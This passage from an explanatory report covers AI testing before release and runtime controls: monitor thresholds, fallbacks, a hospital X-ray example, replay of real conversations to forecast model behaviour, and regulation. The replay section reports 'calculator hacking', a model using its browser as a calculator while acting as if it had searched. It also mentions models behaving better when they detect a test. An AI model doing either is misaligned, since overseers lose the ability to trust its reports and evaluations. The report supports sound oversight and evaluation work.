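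Random assignment would remove this problem. The router would flag conversations as usual, and the system would then decide at random whether to act on each flag. Graders would judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Assigning whole conversations would be better than assigning single messages, because one reply affects what the person writes next. OpenAI has run experiments of this general kind. In early tests on real traffic, it found that excessive flattery was less common with the new GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

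Such an experiment would not need to be large by the standards of these services. If switching cut undesirable replies from 10% to 5%, about 430 sensitive conversations in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To find enough for both groups, the hypothetical router described earlier would have to screen about 2 million messages, counting each as a separate conversation. It would also flag many harmless conversations by mistake, which researchers could use to check whether switching made those conversations worse.

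Withholding a safer model from someone who may be in danger raises an ethical objection. During the gradual rollout, OpenAI could have randomised the order in which users received the routing. It could also generate replies from both models, send only the one it believes to be safer, and ask clinicians to compare the two. This comparison would measure the quality of the reply but not its effect on the person.

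Anthropic could randomly assign requests inside its safety margin, which it already considers very likely harmless, to Fable 5 or Opus and measure how much accuracy users lose when Opus answers. Nobody should let randomly chosen weapons requests through to Fable 5. To measure the fallback's benefit, Anthropic could give vetted participants safe stand-ins for dangerous tasks and randomly assign each participant to Fable 5 with the fallback, Fable 5 without it, or Opus alone. If the fallback works as intended, participants who have it should get little more help than those who use only Opus.

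## How testing before release and runtime controls depend on each other

Engineers need cases with known answers to set a monitor's threshold, and they usually collect these cases before release. Once the system is in use, alarms and reported errors show them what their tests left out.

Engineers use four results from testing before release to set up runtime controls. The conditions in which the system passed its tests become its operational design domain (ODD). Error rates for each type of input determine which model the selector uses for that type. Results on calibration cases determine the monitor's threshold, and a trial shows whether the fallback does better than the model on the inputs the monitor rejects.

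Operating the system, in turn, exposes it to inputs that nobody thought of, shows how often the monitor raises alarms, and reveals failures that engineers can turn into new tests. The US Air Force traditionally checks a new aircraft against its technical specification, then has representative crews use it in realistic conditions. Testing ends when the aircraft is fully operational. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of the Air Force study cited earlier, describes this process as unsuitable for AI, because deployed models are certain to meet conditions that were missing from their training data. Engineers have to detect when a model's behaviour changes, retrain it, and test the new version on both old and new conditions.

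Engineers must design the aircraft to record what its sensors received in a form usable for training. Units near the front may also lack a fast enough connection to send the data back. Some self-driving systems reduce the amount of data by saving only the moments when the AI and the driver disagree, but this leaves out errors that the driver would also have made.

### One threshold from calibration to revision

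Suppose a hospital uses a model to check chest X-rays for pneumonia. A monitor accepts an answer if the model's confidence is at least 0.90, and a radiologist reads the other X-rays. The hospital requires that at most 1.5% of accepted answers be wrong. In a calibration set of 4,000 X-rays, the monitor accepts 3,400 answers, of which 34 are wrong. The error rate is 1.0% and its 95% upper confidence bound is 1.3%, so the threshold meets the hospital's requirement.

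At release, the team records the threshold along with the model version, the scanner types in the calibration set and the expected rejection rate of 15%. The hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a day, so it plans for radiologists to read about 150 of them.

The hospital then buys portable bedside scanners, which soon take half of its X-rays. The rejection rate rises to 24%, because it is still 15% for the old scanners but 33% for the portable ones. The rise shows that the images have changed, but not whether the accepted answers are still good enough. Radiologists read only the rejected X-rays, so they would not notice errors among the accepted ones.

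To find out, the team has radiologists read a random sample of 300 accepted X-rays from the portable scanners. They find 12 errors (4%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 7%, so the error rate is clearly above the limit. At that rate, about 13 wrong answers a day are getting through from these scanners.

The team removes portable X-rays from the ODD and sends them all to radiologists while it collects more labelled examples. It uses some of these to choose a stricter threshold of 0.96 for portable X-rays, then tests the threshold on 2,000 others. The monitor accepts 1,040 answers, of which eight are wrong, and the upper bound on the error rate is 1.4%. The new threshold passes, but the monitor now rejects 48% of portable X-rays. Radiologists would have to read 315 X-rays a day in total, more than twice as many as the hospital planned for. Before using the threshold, the team has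 to check that the radiologists can read that many without becoming slower or less accurate.

The 12 errors become test cases for every later version of the model. The team cannot use them to estimate an error rate, because it chose them for being errors, and a new model that gets all 12 right may still be worse overall. The team also has to keep randomly checking accepted answers, because the next change may not affect the rejection rate.

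### Testing the controls themselves

Runtime controls can fail, so they need TEVV too. Engineers have to count the monitor's misses and false alarms using errors from the model it will monitor. They have to test each model on the inputs the selector will send it. A model might be right on 95% of all X-rays but on only 85% of those taken with portable machines. If the selector sends it only portable X-rays, the relevant accuracy is 85%. Engineers also have to test the fallback on inputs that the monitor rejects.

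The handover to a person needs its own test, because all the components can work while the connection between them fails. An alarm may appear on a screen that nobody is watching, or a radiologist may receive the X-ray without the patient's history. Engineers should also switch the monitor off during a test, because if the system treats the lack of an alarm as acceptance, a crashed monitor will let every error through.

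Improving one component can make the whole system worse. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 inputs and its monitor catches 60 of the errors, so 40 get through. The team replaces the model with one that is wrong on only 60 inputs. The new model is more confident when it is wrong, so the monitor catches only 10 of its errors and 50 get through. A test of the new model alone would show an improvement. To find the problem, the team has to test the model and monitor together, and it should retest the whole system after changing any component.

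### A test plan for two models, a monitor and a human fallback

Suppose the hospital decides that 315 readings a day is too many and trains a second model on portable X-rays. A selector reads the scanner type from the image file and chooses the model. The monitor checks the model's answer, and a radiologist reads the X-ray if the monitor rejects it. The team could test the system on X-rays it did not use for training or calibration.

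| Part | Test | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | 1,000 X-rays from both kinds of scanner, plus 100 files with no scanner type | Every X-ray goes to the right model, or to a radiologist if the type is missing |
| Models | Both models answer 2,000 X-rays from each kind of scanner | Each model makes fewer errors than the other on the X-rays it will receive |
| Monitor | The same X-rays, with separate counts for each kind of scanner | The upper bound on errors among accepted answers is at most 1.5%, and the monitor rejects at most 20% |
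| Radiologists | 400 rejected X-rays, mixed into ordinary work | They make fewer errors than the models did on the same X-rays |
| Handover | A day at the highest expected workload, with the monitor off for an hour | Radiologists read 95% of rejected X-rays within an hour, and no unchecked answer reaches a doctor |
| Whole system | 4,000 new X-rays | Fewer errors than the best fixed model, and no more than radiologists reading everything |
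| Trial run | Four weeks of current X-rays, with the results hidden from doctors | The rejection rate is within 3 percentage points of the forecast |

Testing the whole system shows whether it is worth using. Suppose the best fixed model would be wrong on 320 of the 4,000 X-rays, and the selector reduces that to 200. The monitor rejects 700 answers, 164 of them wrong, so 36 errors get through. If radiologists read those 700 X-rays and are wrong on 6% of them, they add 42 errors, for a total of 78. Radiologists reading all 4,000 X-rays would make 120 errors if they were wrong on 3% of them. In this example, the system makes fewer errors than radiologists alone, and they read less than a fifth of the X-rays.

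If the radiologists fail their own test, the hospital has to improve the fallback before it makes the threshold any stricter.

### Replaying real conversations before release

A test plan works only if the test cases resemble actual use. OpenAI has tried an intermediate method that takes its cases from the use of an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls these tests production benchmarks with representative prompts. They work as follows:

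1. Take recent conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, and remove details that identify the user.
2. Delete the last reply in each conversation and have GPT-5.4 Thinking write a new one.
3. Automatically label each new reply for problems such as harassment or deception.
4. Use the share of replies with each problem as a forecast for the new model.

For harassment, OpenAI forecast that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its policy, or about one violation in 2,100 replies. The company expected fewer violations in deployment because other safeguards would stop some of them. The forecast covers only the model, so it does not test the runtime controls. An operator could test them by replaying the same conversations with the monitor and fallback switched on, which would also help estimate how often the monitor would raise an alarm.

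Replaying past conversations with a new model can indicate how often it will fail in ordinary use, which OpenAI's usual tests on difficult conversations cannot. Replayed conversations also look less like tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to tell real use from evaluations. The model labelled as evaluations about 5% of both real and replayed conversations, and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests. A model that behaves better when it detects a test is therefore less likely to distort the results of a replay.

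Williams and colleagues at OpenAI also checked the forecasts against later behaviour, tracking 20 kinds of problem in about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Where the rate of a problem changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. They could compare replay with the usual difficult conversations only for disallowed content, such as sexual material, where replay was right in 92% of cases and the difficult conversations in 54%. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be about 7 or 15.

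For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay at its GPT-5.2 level. Replay was closer for eight of the 11 problems whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. Developers don't know before release which rates will change most, so they cannot use replay only where it works best. Unlike an assumption of no change, though, replay can warn them of an increase.

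The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The rates should have matched, but the replay software differed from the live service, and this difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

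The researchers finalized their GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the outcomes, but made them with software they had updated after the release. The same AI graders labelled the replayed and real conversations, so if they miss some kinds of deception, they will miss them in both. The forecast can then look accurate even though both figures are too low.

Replay is also unsuitable for rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The method replaces a single reply, so it cannot show how a user would respond to the new one. Past conversations also cannot show what people will ask of a new model with new abilities. The sample left out business customers, developers using the API and conversations with attached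 files.

Agents are harder to replay because their actions could damage live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. When the simulating model had the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, a model asked to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

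Outside testers do not have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Using WildChat increased the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but it could still help an independent tester find common problems.

### What surveys of current practice found missing

Most published monitoring methods have had little testing in actual use. Of the 136 publications that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, only 18 (13.2%) included an evaluation in industry or with practitioners. About half used laboratory experiments, simulations or similar methods, and 23.5% proposed a method without a real evaluation. Of the 36 sources in the review from outside the formal research literature, such as company websites and blogs, 22 were proposals without a real evaluation and only one had an industrial evaluation. Companies may have tested their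 tools privately, but buyers cannot use unpublished results to judge them.

Across the whole review, 56 publications stated no limitations. Some of the rest reported that engineers had to set thresholds by hand or experts had to label data. Others made unrealistic assumptions, such as that correct answers arrive without delay. In the hospital example, a monitor that needed an immediate diagnosis for every X-ray would work in a test on old records but not in the clinic.

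In NIST's report AI 800-4 (March 2026), Rao and colleagues studied current monitoring practice using 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants in total. They found no generally trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. Participants also lacked performance baselines, thresholds for deciding when a change requires action, and reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. Some did not know what to do after an alarm or who was responsible for fixing the problem. Each of these gaps would have mattered in the hospital. For example, if the team had not recorded a 15% rejection rate at release, it could not have recognised 24% as unusual.

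Participants also asked which measures from pre-release testing would still be valid after release. They worried about the cost of monitoring agents on long tasks, the shortage of qualified staff and the difficulty of combining logs from many computers. Human reviewers may be unable to keep up as a service grows.

Experts can identify these problems, but their opinions do not measure how well monitoring works. NIST staff took notes at the workshops, and two reviewers sorted the statements into categories. A problem that came up often may be common or just easy to notice. Evaluating a monitor requires counting the errors it catches and misses, even if every participant trusts it.

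### Legal duties and official guidance

Laws and official guidance can require an organisation to collect data about an AI system without requiring it to stop wrong answers. For example, Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to actively collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The article does not require a component that checks each answer, so a monthly analysis of records could be enough.

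Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action.

Other parts of the Act are closer to runtime control. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and, where appropriate, stop them, but it does not require an automatic monitor. Article 60 sets stricter rules for trials in real conditions before release. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions and, after a serious incident, must reduce the risk immediately or suspend the trial.

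The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the compliance dates for some AI systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission must publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by September 2, 2027. This replaces an earlier requirement for a binding template, a change that a Council of the European Union document presents as giving providers more flexibility.

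The start date of the monitoring duties is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that Articles 72 and 73 have applied to AI built into regulated products since August 2, 2026. The original proposal delayed only the technical requirements in Chapter III, and the monitoring duties are in Chapter IX. If this is right, product makers must already collect data on their compliance with requirements that will not apply until 2028.

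*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires future EU aviation rules on AI safety components to take the AI Act's technical requirements into account. These include human oversight but not the monitoring duties in the Act's Article 72. EASA's guidance is closer to runtime control because it advises monitoring the model's input, output and internal description of the scene.

In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their medical devices may have caused. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also approve planned changes to an AI model in advance. Under its December 2024 guidance, manufacturers should describe each change and the tests the new version must pass. If the FDA approves the plan, they can make the changes without another application. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends monitoring performance after release. Neither document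 sets a general requirement for devices to check individual answers and reject those that fail.

US defence policy requires runtime intervention only for weapons. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and new tests if machine learning changes how a weapon operates. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within set limits of time and area must stop or request operator input. The directive does not cover other military AI, such as software that sorts images. Also in 2023, the National Academies found that the Air Force had no standard process for testing and maintaining AI. These US documents predate 2026, so manufacturers and contractors need to check for later versions.

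### Whether monitoring encourages weaker testing

A company that expects a monitor to catch errors has a reason to test its model less. Suppose the company accepts errors on up to 2% of inputs. With a monitor that catches half of all errors, it could release a model that is wrong on 4% of inputs and let through errors on 2%. People would be no safer than with an unmonitored model that was wrong on 2%. If the company had tested the monitor poorly and it actually caught only a quarter of the errors, errors would get through on 3% of inputs.

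Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that AI companies tend to move fast even where mistakes have serious consequences, and that customers may not pay for monitoring. This evidence of commercial pressure is some reason to worry that companies with monitors test their models less, but it does not show that they do.

The main argument for relying on monitors is that no practical test can cover every use. By the 3/n bound, even if a million independent tests produce no errors, the true error rate could still be about three in a million. Conditions can also change after testing. The hospital, for example, could not have tested its model on portable scanners it had not yet decided to buy. OpenAI started its tests from real conversations and still underestimated the frequency of one problem by a factor of 21.

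This is a good argument for adding a monitor, but not for testing less. Engineers use test results to set the threshold, plan the workload and choose the fallback, so cutting the tests also makes the monitor less trustworthy. A company can show whether it is relying more on its controls by publishing error rates with them on and off, as testers published Fable 5's scores with and without fallback. If the error rate with the controls off rises from one release to the next, the company is using the monitor to compensate for a worse model.

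A regulator could go further and require every model to meet the safety standard without its monitor. That would remove the incentive but also prohibit some useful systems. The hospital's model may meet the 1.5% limit only because radiologists read the uncertain cases, and runtime assurance is designed for a main controller that nobody can verify. For these systems, testing should be strictest for the monitor, the handover and the fallback.
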